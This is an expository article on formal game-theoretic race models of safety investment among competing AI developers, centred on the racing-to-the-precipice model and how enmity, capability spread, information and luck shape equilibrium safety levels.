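# Formal race models of safety investment among competing AI developers

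## What a race model is and what it leaves out

A race model is a small mathematical game in which several developers compete to be the first to build a dangerous technology. Each can go faster by taking less care, but this raises the chance of a disaster that may hurt all of them. The modeler specifies what the developers want and what they can do, then works out how much care each would take if it followed its own interest and expected the others to do the same. Economists have used such games since about 1980 to study companies racing for a patent. Since 2013 researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence, where the worry is that companies or states will skimp on safety because a rival might finish first.

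A race model can treat safety as a single delay before a single finish line, or as a burden that recurs with each new generation of AI system a developer builds. The model that started the literature on AI races uses a single delay, as do several of its successors. AI companies release new systems several times a year, so it matters how far these models' predictions hold in a race of many generations.

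### The parts of a model

The players in a race model may be companies, research teams or states. Their number, n, tends to be small, and many recent papers have only two.

The players choose between care and speed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause or race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each player chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into research on stronger models, while its safety effort stays fixed.

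The model also needs a rule for who wins. The faster developer can always finish first, or the rule can allow for luck, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model. In their formula, two equally able states that both pause each have an even chance of winning. If one of them races instead, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent when the technology is fairly predictable and to about 68 percent when their measure of uncertainty is twice as large. Much depends on this number because it measures what a developer gains by cutting corners.

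Race models differ in their rule for when disaster strikes. Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's care, so a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Other models use a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. With a hazard, the danger can depend on how long the race lasts and how fast the developers go. The damage also need not fall on everyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which a setback could hit only a player who won or tied, and became more likely the more often that player had been careless.

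The last part of the model is the payoffs, which are what winning, losing and disaster are worth to each player. The prize is the reward that goes only to the winner. A loser may still benefit from a rival's success, and modellers often represent this with enmity, e, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much worse a rival's success is for a developer than its own. A developer does not mind who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

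### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, are building the same system. Success is worth 100 to the one that gets there first. Losing is worth 0, and so is a disaster. A careful developer's system never causes a disaster, and a careless developer's system causes one time in five. A careless developer always beats a careful one; if both choose alike, a coin toss settles the race. These are the average payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

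| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A is careless** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If both developers are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning a payoff of 100, so each has an expected payoff of 50. A careless developer facing a careful one is sure to win, but its system has only an 80% chance of working, so its expected payoff is 80. If both are careless, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the expected payoff is 40.

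A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other does. If B is careful, A gets 50 from being careful and 80 from being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 from being careful and 40 from being careless. Carelessness is therefore A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. The only one in this game is for both developers to be careless. Each then expects 40 instead of the 50 it would expect if both were careful, and together they run a one-in-five risk of disaster without either gaining a lead.

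Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, this structure also underlies the familiar argument that nobody can risk stopping AI development because somebody else will carry on. Whether the argument holds depends on the payoffs, and the real ones may differ from those above.

Finding a game's equilibria identifies its stable outcomes but is not enough to predict which one will occur. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which they will choose. Players can also reach an equilibrium without solving equations. Armstrong and colleagues imagine research teams that each trim their precautions a little, see the others do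 the same, and trim again, until a further cut no longer benefits them.

### One choice, many rounds, or a changing position

The game in the table is static: each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other has chosen, and the outcome follows.

In a repeated game, the players face the same choice each round and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose A and B play the game above with an 80 percent chance after each round that another will follow. Each stays careful until the other is careless, and is then careless in every later round. If both stay careful, each can expect 50 a round over an average of five rounds, or 250. A developer that turns careless gets 80 in that round and 40 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, or 240. Mutual care is therefore now an equilibrium, but it stops being one if the chance of another round drops below 75 percent. Mutual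 carelessness is still an equilibrium too.

That sum assumes a disaster spoils only one round. If a disaster ended the game for both developers, abandoning restraint would be worth only about 151, compared with the same 250, because the careless developer would also be risking all future rounds. So the prospect of future generations can make restraint easier to sustain, at least when rivals can see and respond to each other's choices.

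Fernández Domingos and Han also used an 80 percent chance of continuing, after a guaranteed five rounds, but in their race a careless choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and a careful one only 1. After ten rounds, a player who was always careless had moved 15 steps and one who was always careful had moved 10. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race of the same design, in which carelessness beats care in any single round and its only disadvantage comes later, through accumulated risk.

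A game is dynamic when a choice today changes the game the players face tomorrow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, safety research advances at its own rate, and the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do when ahead, behind, or level, and when capability is above or below what safety research can support. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing capability only as fast as safety research advances. Economists usually require strategies in such games to be subgame perfect, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. Each strategy must remain a best response from every position that could arise, which rules out threats that nobody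 would carry out.

A model can include change over time without being a dynamic game in this sense. In Gan's model, capability, safety knowledge and hazard all change from month to month. But each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot speed up or slow down in response to a rival's moves during the race.

### From patents to AI

The mathematics of race models comes from the economics of invention. In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention, each decides how much to spend on research, and the first to succeed gets the patent. IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014) traces the literature to Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979) and to Lee and Wilde (1980).

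In the earliest of these models, a firm's chance of making the discovery depended on its current spending and not on its past research, so no firm could ever be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed this out in 1983 in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. They let experience accumulate, which produced leaders and followers, and analysed the race as a dynamic game. Their multi-stage races are also relevant to AI development, where one generation of systems follows another. But research in the patent literature was never dangerous, and at worst a firm could spend its money and lose.

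Armstrong and colleagues added danger to the race model in an eight-page report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in October 2013. In their model, the winning team gained speed by giving up some safety, rather than by spending more on research. A journal version followed in 2016. Over the next years, a fairly small group of researchers extended the idea. Among them were Han and colleagues, who from 2020 used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

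Economists began studying AI races in large numbers only in 2025 and 2026. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled the choice between restraint and racing in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applied finance theory on when to make an irreversible investment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied firms choosing between deploying first and waiting to learn from a rival's experiment. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. Drew Fudenberg, one of the four economists who wrote the 1983 paper, returned to the subject of races with Koh in September 2026. Just after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company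 Anthropic, had called for slowing frontier AI development, they asked when profit-seeking firms could do that without a government forcing them to.

### What a model can establish

A race model can show which assumptions produce which behaviour. If a disaster in the table's game gives each developer a payoff of −200 instead of 0, carelessness against a careful rival brings 40 on average, less than the 50 from care, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Against a careless rival, carelessness is still better by 40, because it brings 0 on average and care brings −40. That difference would be the same if the disaster were a thousand times worse, because the careless rival creates the one-in-five risk whatever A does.

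Two published results that seem to contradict each other both appear in this game. According to Tan's summary of their report, Abraham and colleagues found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan found that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to hold back or deploy. Tan's explanation is that Abraham and colleagues model the moment before the race, when the rival might still show restraint, whereas Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Both derivations are correct, and the remaining disagreement is about whether, in the real world, a developer can still lower the risk by holding back or a rival has already determined it.

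A race model cannot supply the actual probability of disaster. The modeler has to assume that probability, or something that determines it, at the start. Gan assumes that labs at full speed would pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives from these and other inputs that a common rule, one limit on research that binds every lab, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate catastrophe risk. If the assumed full-speed probability is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of competition in the model reproduces the racing speed that Gan started from. Roussel and colleagues also assume the 15 percent risk in their model, which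 they base on surveys of AI researchers.

The direction of an effect is usually more reliable than its size, but it can also reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of advanced AI, but raises or lowers the risk of doom depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

Modellers also leave things out to keep the algebra manageable. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several such simplifications. Their states act as single rational players, although real governments face elections and factions. Both states consider losing control of AI equally bad, and neither can choose to continue while spending more on safety. Armstrong and colleagues list uncertain capabilities and unequal enmities among the refinements they skipped. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong,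 Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), offers lessons for policy only "should these results persist in more realistic models". Roussel and colleagues also note that the race ends when somebody wins it, a simplification that probably matters more for AI than for patents. A developer that loses such a race never gets another try, and the winner never has to invest in safety again.

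## The racing-to-the-precipice model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and each decides once, before the race, how much care to take. Later work still builds on this model. Gan credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and Roussel and colleagues use the same structure for their two-state game. The version published in *AI & Society* is six pages long, and most of the mathematics involves comparing a small gain with a small loss.

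### The rules

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The model draws each team's c independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and mu. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner then switches on its AI. The project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

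Suppose mu is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. They choose safety levels of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The second team wins by taking less care than the first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.7. If it had matched the first team's safety level of 0.6, its score would have been 0.1 and it would have lost.

The payoff of 0 covers any outcome that destroys the technology's value for everybody. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates these rules and then adds a profit-sharing agreement. It notes that such an outcome need not mean extinction. An accident that led governments to ban the technology completely would also fit.

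### The equilibrium when nobody knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or each team knows everyone's. In the first and simplest case, teams have no information that would give them reason to behave differently from one another, so the task is to find a single safety level that no team wants to leave while the others keep to it.

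Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε, so its capability must lie in a band of width ε just below that rival's. Since its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width mu, the probability of this is ε/mu. The number of rivals does not affect this probability, because only the best of them matters.

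Winning is worth s to the team because its AI works with probability s. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/mu.

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, since all the teams are in the same position, and the team now faces an extra probability ε of ruining its own victory. The expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the two sides balance:

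es/mu = 1/n, so **s = mu/(en)**

If mu is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − mu/(en).

If three teams with mu = 1 and e = 1 all start at a safety level of 0.9, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.9 more than a loss, so the team gains 0.009. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033, so each team benefits from making the cut. If all three were at 0.2, a further cut would gain a team only 0.002 and still lose it 0.0033, so it would do better to raise its safety level. The teams settle at one third, where the gain equals the loss and the probability of disaster is two thirds. With e = 0.5, the gain from each cut is half as large, and the teams settle at two thirds, with a one-in-three chance of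 disaster.

Safety stops falling before it reaches zero because a win is worth less when the winner's AI is likely to fail. Still, no team benefits from the decline. When all three teams choose the same safety level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever that level is. With e = 1, each team expects a payoff of 1/9 at the equilibrium, compared with 1/3 if all had chosen full safety.

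### Checking large changes

Armstrong and colleagues consider only small changes in s. That leaves open whether a team could gain by a drastic one, such as dropping its precautions altogether. The case of two teams with e = 1 and mu = 1 is easy to check by hand. The formula gives s = 0.5. If one team stays there, the other faces these prospects:

| Its own safety level | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
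|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 28.1% | 0.211 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 |

A team that takes no precautions nearly always wins, but its AI then always fails. Full precautions would keep the team from ever causing a disaster, but it would lose seven times in eight, and a loss is worth nothing to it when enmity e = 1. The team's best choice is a safety level of 0.5.

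The result extends to any number of teams and any enmity. If a team cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning is at most 1/n + ε/mu, while the advantage of a win over a loss falls from es to es − ε. In an equilibrium below full safety, es equals mu/n, so the chance multiplied by the advantage is at most mu(1/n² − ε²/mu²). For any cut, this is below the starting value of mu/n². A similar calculation rules out large increases in safety.

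### What mu and e measure

The capability spread, mu, is measured in the same units as safety. When mu = 1, moving from no precautions to full precautions lowers a team's score by as much as the entire capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When mu = 10, it lowers the score by a tenth of that gap. A large mu therefore describes a technology in which skill and resources mostly decide who wins, and skimping on safety gives little advantage.

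A larger mu lowers the risk, eventually to zero, because it spreads the teams over a wider range of capability and so makes a given cut in safety less likely to carry a team past its best rival. The expected loss from the cut stays at ε/n, because a team's chance of winning anyway does not depend on mu. With three teams and e = 1, doubling mu from 1 to 2 raises safety from one third to two thirds, and the risk disappears at mu = 3. Near mu = 0, the slightest cut decides the race, and the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk also falls with mu when teams know their own or everyone's capabilities. They think policy can do little about mu, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

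Enmity affects developers' choices by changing how much they value winning. Bova and colleagues interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a developer regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Because e is a ratio, it depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

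The 2013 model can already represent a disaster that is worse than a safe win is good, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from it. Only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect the teams' choices. In Roussel and colleagues' notation, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a win 1 gives the 2013 payoffs with e = W/(1 + C). With three teams, mu = 1 and a winner who takes everything (W = 1), the safety level is one third if a disaster is no worse than losing (C = 0) and two thirds if it is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). At C = 2, the teams choose full safety.

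The no-information model predicts danger only when enmity, e, is greater than mu/n. For two teams with mu = 1, this means each must consider a rival's success more than half as bad as a disaster. A company that took extinction seriously would probably put the figure far lower, and the model would then predict no race to the bottom. The model can still predict danger at low enmity if skimping on safety is a very effective way to get ahead; if mu is 0.2, an enmity above 0.1 is enough. Danger could also arise because developers misjudge the risk or disagree about it, but the model leaves this out by assuming that every team knows exactly how much risk a given safety level carries. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a refined version could include uncertainty about safety levels.

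### How much depends on the assumptions

The model subtracts safety from capability one for one, but this rate is mostly a choice of units. If full safety lowered the score by k points instead of 1, the equilibrium would be mu/(ken), so doubling k has the same effect as halving mu.

The linear trade-off between safety and speed is harder to defend. It implies that raising the chance of avoiding disaster from 10 to 11 percent slows a team as much as raising it from 98 to 99 percent, though the last few points are presumably the hardest. Suppose instead that a safety level of s takes s² off the score, so that early precautions slow a team less than late ones. With three teams and mu = 1, the equilibrium safety level rises from 0.33 to 0.41 at e = 1 but falls from 0.67 to 0.58 at e = 0.5. Lower enmity still increases safety, but by less. Full safety also becomes harder to reach, which weakens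 the model's most reassuring result.

Other researchers have dropped the subtraction rule. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers split their spending between safety and performance, so the price of computing power affects both. The model's equilibria have to be found numerically. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the trade-off is about timing, as states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. All these versions assume a trade-off between care and speed. Where safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, some precautions would not lower a developer's score.

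The rule that the highest score always wins contributes more to the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model for two states by adding luck. Its decisiveness parameter sets how reliably a lead in score produces a win, and the 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead is enough. With mu = 1 and e = 1, the safety level in that case is 0.5. The formula gives about 0.69 if a lead of half a point wins 92 percent of the time, and full safety if the same lead wins 73 percent of the time. When the result is largely a matter of luck, sacrificing safety improves the chance of winning too little to be worth the risk.

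They illustrate this with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. Spending on the bomb rose steeply and, in their account, safety received a smaller share of the effort. The example fits their argument, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes regardless of what the physicists knew.

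The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues make this true almost by definition, because they count a team as the winner if its careless system causes a disaster before anyone else has finished. But developers test unfinished systems, and those who fall behind may keep testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the American satellite that failed in December 1957, two months before one succeeded, and ask what happens if every such attempt carries some risk. They make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. With two states, no luck, mu = 1 and e = 1, equal weights cut the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. Each state's precautions now determine only half of overall safety if it wins, so it loses only half as much by cutting corners.

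*Information in risky technology races*, a summary by the same researchers of their work, calls two of the model's assumptions unrealistic: that victory is certain and that the risk comes only from the winner. Correcting one raises the estimated danger and correcting the other lowers it, so the original model may overstate or understate the danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on players who ignore safety procedures, so careful players have less to fear from a reckless rival, apart from losing to it.

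When two teams differ in enmity, the more hostile team can lead the milder one to choose less safety. Suppose mu is 1, and one team has an enmity of 0.5 and the other an enmity of 1. Two milder teams would both choose full safety, and two more hostile teams would both choose 0.5. When a milder team faces a more hostile one, the milder team chooses about 0.78 and the hostile team about 0.68. The hostile team wins 60 percent of the time because it gives up less of its score for safety. The total risk of disaster is about 28 percent, compared with none for two milder teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect between states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

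The assumption of a single finish line fits present-day AI development least well. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, competition in AI has no finish line, and rivals soon copy, distil or reverse-engineer what a leader has built. If so, being first is worth less than in the model, which would lower e and raise s. A single finish also means that each developer chooses its safety level only once, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down and later speed up.

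The model describes a single race, and simply repeating it does not show how teams would behave over several. If three teams kept to a safety level of two thirds through five generations, they would have about a 13 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. But teams that expected four more races would choose a different level, because they would have more to lose in the first race and could try again in the second if they lost.

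Another assumption is that teams do not know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that AI researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, and so could not tell how capable they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound, since real states are likely to have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. Companies that can compare each new system with their rivals' are even more likely to have some idea.

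## The capability gap and what competitors know about it

The formula s = mu/(en) applies only when no team knows any capability. When teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the rules and payoffs stay the same but the risk of disaster changes a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability.

### When each team knows only its own capability

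A team that knows its capability, x, can choose its safety level based on x, so the solution is a function, s(x), instead of a single number. More capable teams still get higher scores. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if they didn't, a team would do better to destroy some of its own capability.

With two teams, the rule comes from the same comparison of a small gain with a small loss. A team with capability x wins if its rival is weaker, which happens with probability x/mu. If it cuts its safety by ε, the added risk of spoiling a win lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/mu. The cut also lets it overtake a rival that is only slightly stronger. Stronger teams use part of their extra capability for safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. If safety rises by a for each unit of capability, scores rise by 1 − a, and the chance of overtaking is ε/((1 − a)mu). Overtaking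 is worth es, as before. With s = ax, the gain equals the loss when ea = 1 − a, so a = 1/(1 + e).

With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the rule becomes

**s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**

A team with a capability of en − e + 1 or more chooses full safety. Even a drastic departure from the rule doesn't raise a team's expected payoff. A team with capability x that aims for the score the rule gives to a team with capability z has the highest expected payoff when z = x.

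Weak teams take the risks. A team near the bottom of the capability range would almost never win with its precautions in place, so it loses almost nothing by dropping them, while a strong team would probably have won anyway and endangers that win with each precaution it cuts.

Low enmity reduces the risk of disaster much less when teams know their own capability than when they are ignorant of it. With two teams, mu = 1 and e = 0.1, ignorant teams choose full safety, but teams that know their own capability run a 39 percent risk of disaster, although they hardly mind who wins. The weakest teams take almost no precautions, so a win by one of them would probably cause a disaster. Slightly stronger teams therefore cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and teams at each higher level of capability do the same for the same reason.

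### When every team knows every capability

Suppose A is the most capable team and B comes next, with a capability gap of Δ between them. If A chooses safety level s, B can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. A win would then be worth at most s − Δ to B. If B lets A win, it gets (1 − e)s, because A's AI works with probability s. B therefore leaves A in front as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

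A chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't give B a reason to overtake it, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. Less safety would add risk to a win that A already has, and more would let B win.

B keeps pressure on A by taking even less care than A does. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate B's safety level as 1 − e times A's, which makes their scores equal. When e = 1, B takes no precautions. B loses nothing by taking less care, because only the winner's safety level matters in the model and B does not win.

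The three teams from the last section's example had capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, with mu = 1. If e = 1 and no team knows any capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of one third. If each team knows only its own capability, the strongest team chooses 0.3. If every team knows all three capabilities, it chooses 0.2, the size of its lead, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If the middle team's capability were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the leader's safety level would triple to 0.6 with full knowledge but stay at 0.3 when each team knows only its own capability. Bova and colleagues base their profit-sharing model on the full-knowledge case.

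### How knowledge changes the risk

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams it works out as follows:

| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1, mu = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, mu = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 73% |

At e = 1 and mu = 2, the better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3. If it knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level to half that capability, so its safety level averages 2/3. With full knowledge, it sets its safety level equal to the gap between the teams, which also averages 2/3. But safety cannot exceed 1, so any gap beyond 1 adds no more safety, and the average safety level falls to 7/12.

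At e = 0.5 and mu = 0.4, no gap is large enough to be wasted in this way. The leader with full knowledge divides the gap by 0.5, which doubles it, while a team that knows only its own capability divides that capability by 1.5. Full knowledge is then safer than knowing only one's own capability, although ignorance is safer than either.

Armstrong and colleagues say this reversal can happen when capability spread (mu) and enmity (e) are low, but under their formulas it is fairly common. When mu is below e, and e is below 1, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge for any number of teams. With two teams and e = 0.5, it stays safer until mu reaches about 1.67. Even at e = 1, the two risks are equal until mu exceeds 1.

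Averages hide which races become dangerous. These are the risks for four pairs of teams, again with e = 1 and mu = 2, where ignorant teams would take no risk at all:

| Capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.3 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 85% | 90% |

Full knowledge does by far the most harm when two strong teams discover that they are almost equally capable, but it helps when a team learns that its rival is far behind. Applying the 2013 result to a real race therefore requires some idea of how close the competitors are, because the average risk alone could be badly misleading.

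As skill matters more, risk also falls faster when teams know only their own capability than when they know every team's. With private knowledge, high risk requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. The chance that any one team falls below a given level shrinks as 1/mu, so the chance that all n do shrinks as 1/muⁿ. With full knowledge, risk is high whenever the second team is close behind the leader, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/mu. For two teams with e = 1, doubling mu from 10 to 20 cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.3 percent with private knowledge, but only from 9.7 to 4.9 percent with full knowledge.

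Armstrong and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability spread and enmity are both low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher. They doubt that anyone could control this information very well, and add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

### Adding luck to the race

The danger from close rivals shrinks in the two-state version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where luck also affects who wins. A state that leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a state leading by 0.1 points wins about 65 percent of the time, and one leading by 0.5 points wins about 95 percent of the time.

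They then calculate the risk at an enmity of 0.9 and a capability spread of 1.44. States that know both capabilities run a greater risk than states that know only their own when decisiveness is above about 6, and a smaller risk when it is below that. As decisiveness approaches zero, the risk disappears in both cases. They also prove that states that know neither capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

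Two equally capable states show why luck matters so much when both capabilities are known. In the 2013 model, their gap is zero and so is their safety level. When luck also affects who wins, a state that cuts its safety level s by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. A win is worth es more than a loss, but the added risk lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2. These effects balance at s = 2/(me). With e = 0.9, the safety level is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. A state that does not know its rival's capability has to average over all the rivals it might face. A little luck changes that average much less, so the state's safety level rises more slowly as luck increases.

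This is good evidence that full knowledge is not always more dangerous. The crossing point of 6 is less informative, because at these settings the two cases carry nearly the same risk even without luck. The 2013 formulas, which don't include luck, give a risk of 49.5 percent for both. With a larger capability spread, full knowledge would be clearly riskier without luck, and reversing the order would presumably take more of it.

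Adding luck also removes the strange result that teams who barely care who wins still compete by cutting safety. Even a weak state now has some chance of winning without cutting corners, and a disaster would take that chance away. Full safety for both states is an equilibrium whenever decisiveness m times e is at most 1, whatever the states know. At e = 0.1, this holds for any m up to 10, a level at which a half-point lead wins 99 percent of the time.

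Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They conclude that states should know each other's capabilities early in a race, but that keeping capabilities private is safer near the end or in a mature field. If each new AI system is mostly a larger or refined version of the last, this would imply keeping capabilities private now.

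When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, risk rises under all three information conditions. If enmity is below 1, private knowledge now leads weak states to take more care, because they know that they will probably lose and that their carelessness could still ruin the winner's success. States of moderately high capability now take the greatest risks, and they win more often than weak ones.

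### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four weapons and space programmes:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the space race, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave his satellite programme low priority. When the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close rival, he sped the programme up, and the United States had a satellite in orbit by January 1958. South Africa began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival started a programme in response. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the size of most nuclear arsenals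 is public. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but could see that they had no prospect of catching up.

The missile race is the most interesting case for AI because it involved a false claim. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans raced because they believed they were behind and could not check whether this was true.

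These cases fit the model loosely. In the model, no state has a false belief about how capabilities are distributed, so Khrushchev's bluff could not have worked as it did. The missile buildup was also largely a race to make more of a known weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from a race to invent a new one. Most of the evidence concerns how fast states built weapons, and little of it concerns how much safety they gave up. The cases do show that a government can overreact when it cannot observe a rival's capabilities. Albert Einstein made a similar point when he said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

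### Why a static game misses the value of observation

All these results concern knowledge of capabilities, which the teams cannot change. Knowledge of a rival's actions is different, because the rival can change them. In a static game, however, a team that discovers a rival cutting corners on safety can no longer respond. The rival knows this, so being watched gives it no reason to behave better.

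In a repeated game, developers can respond to what they observe about each other. In the first section's repeated game, a developer expected 250 from staying careful and only 240 from turning careless, because its rival abandoned care in the next round. If the rival finds out one round later, the careless developer gets 80 twice before its payoff drops to 40. Its expected total rises to 272, which is more than the 250 from staying careful, so a one-round delay is enough to break the agreement.

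*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance by the leading firm may set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger is over once both have stopped. At some point, the technology becomes so risky that a firm whose rival has stopped would want to stop as well. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never advances past this point in any equilibrium, because either firm can stop there knowing that its rival will notice and follow.

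The result depends on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until the rival finds out, a firm that has stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. If detection is slow enough, each firm's best response to a rival that keeps racing is to race too, and both may continue until disaster strikes, though equilibria in which both stop still exist.

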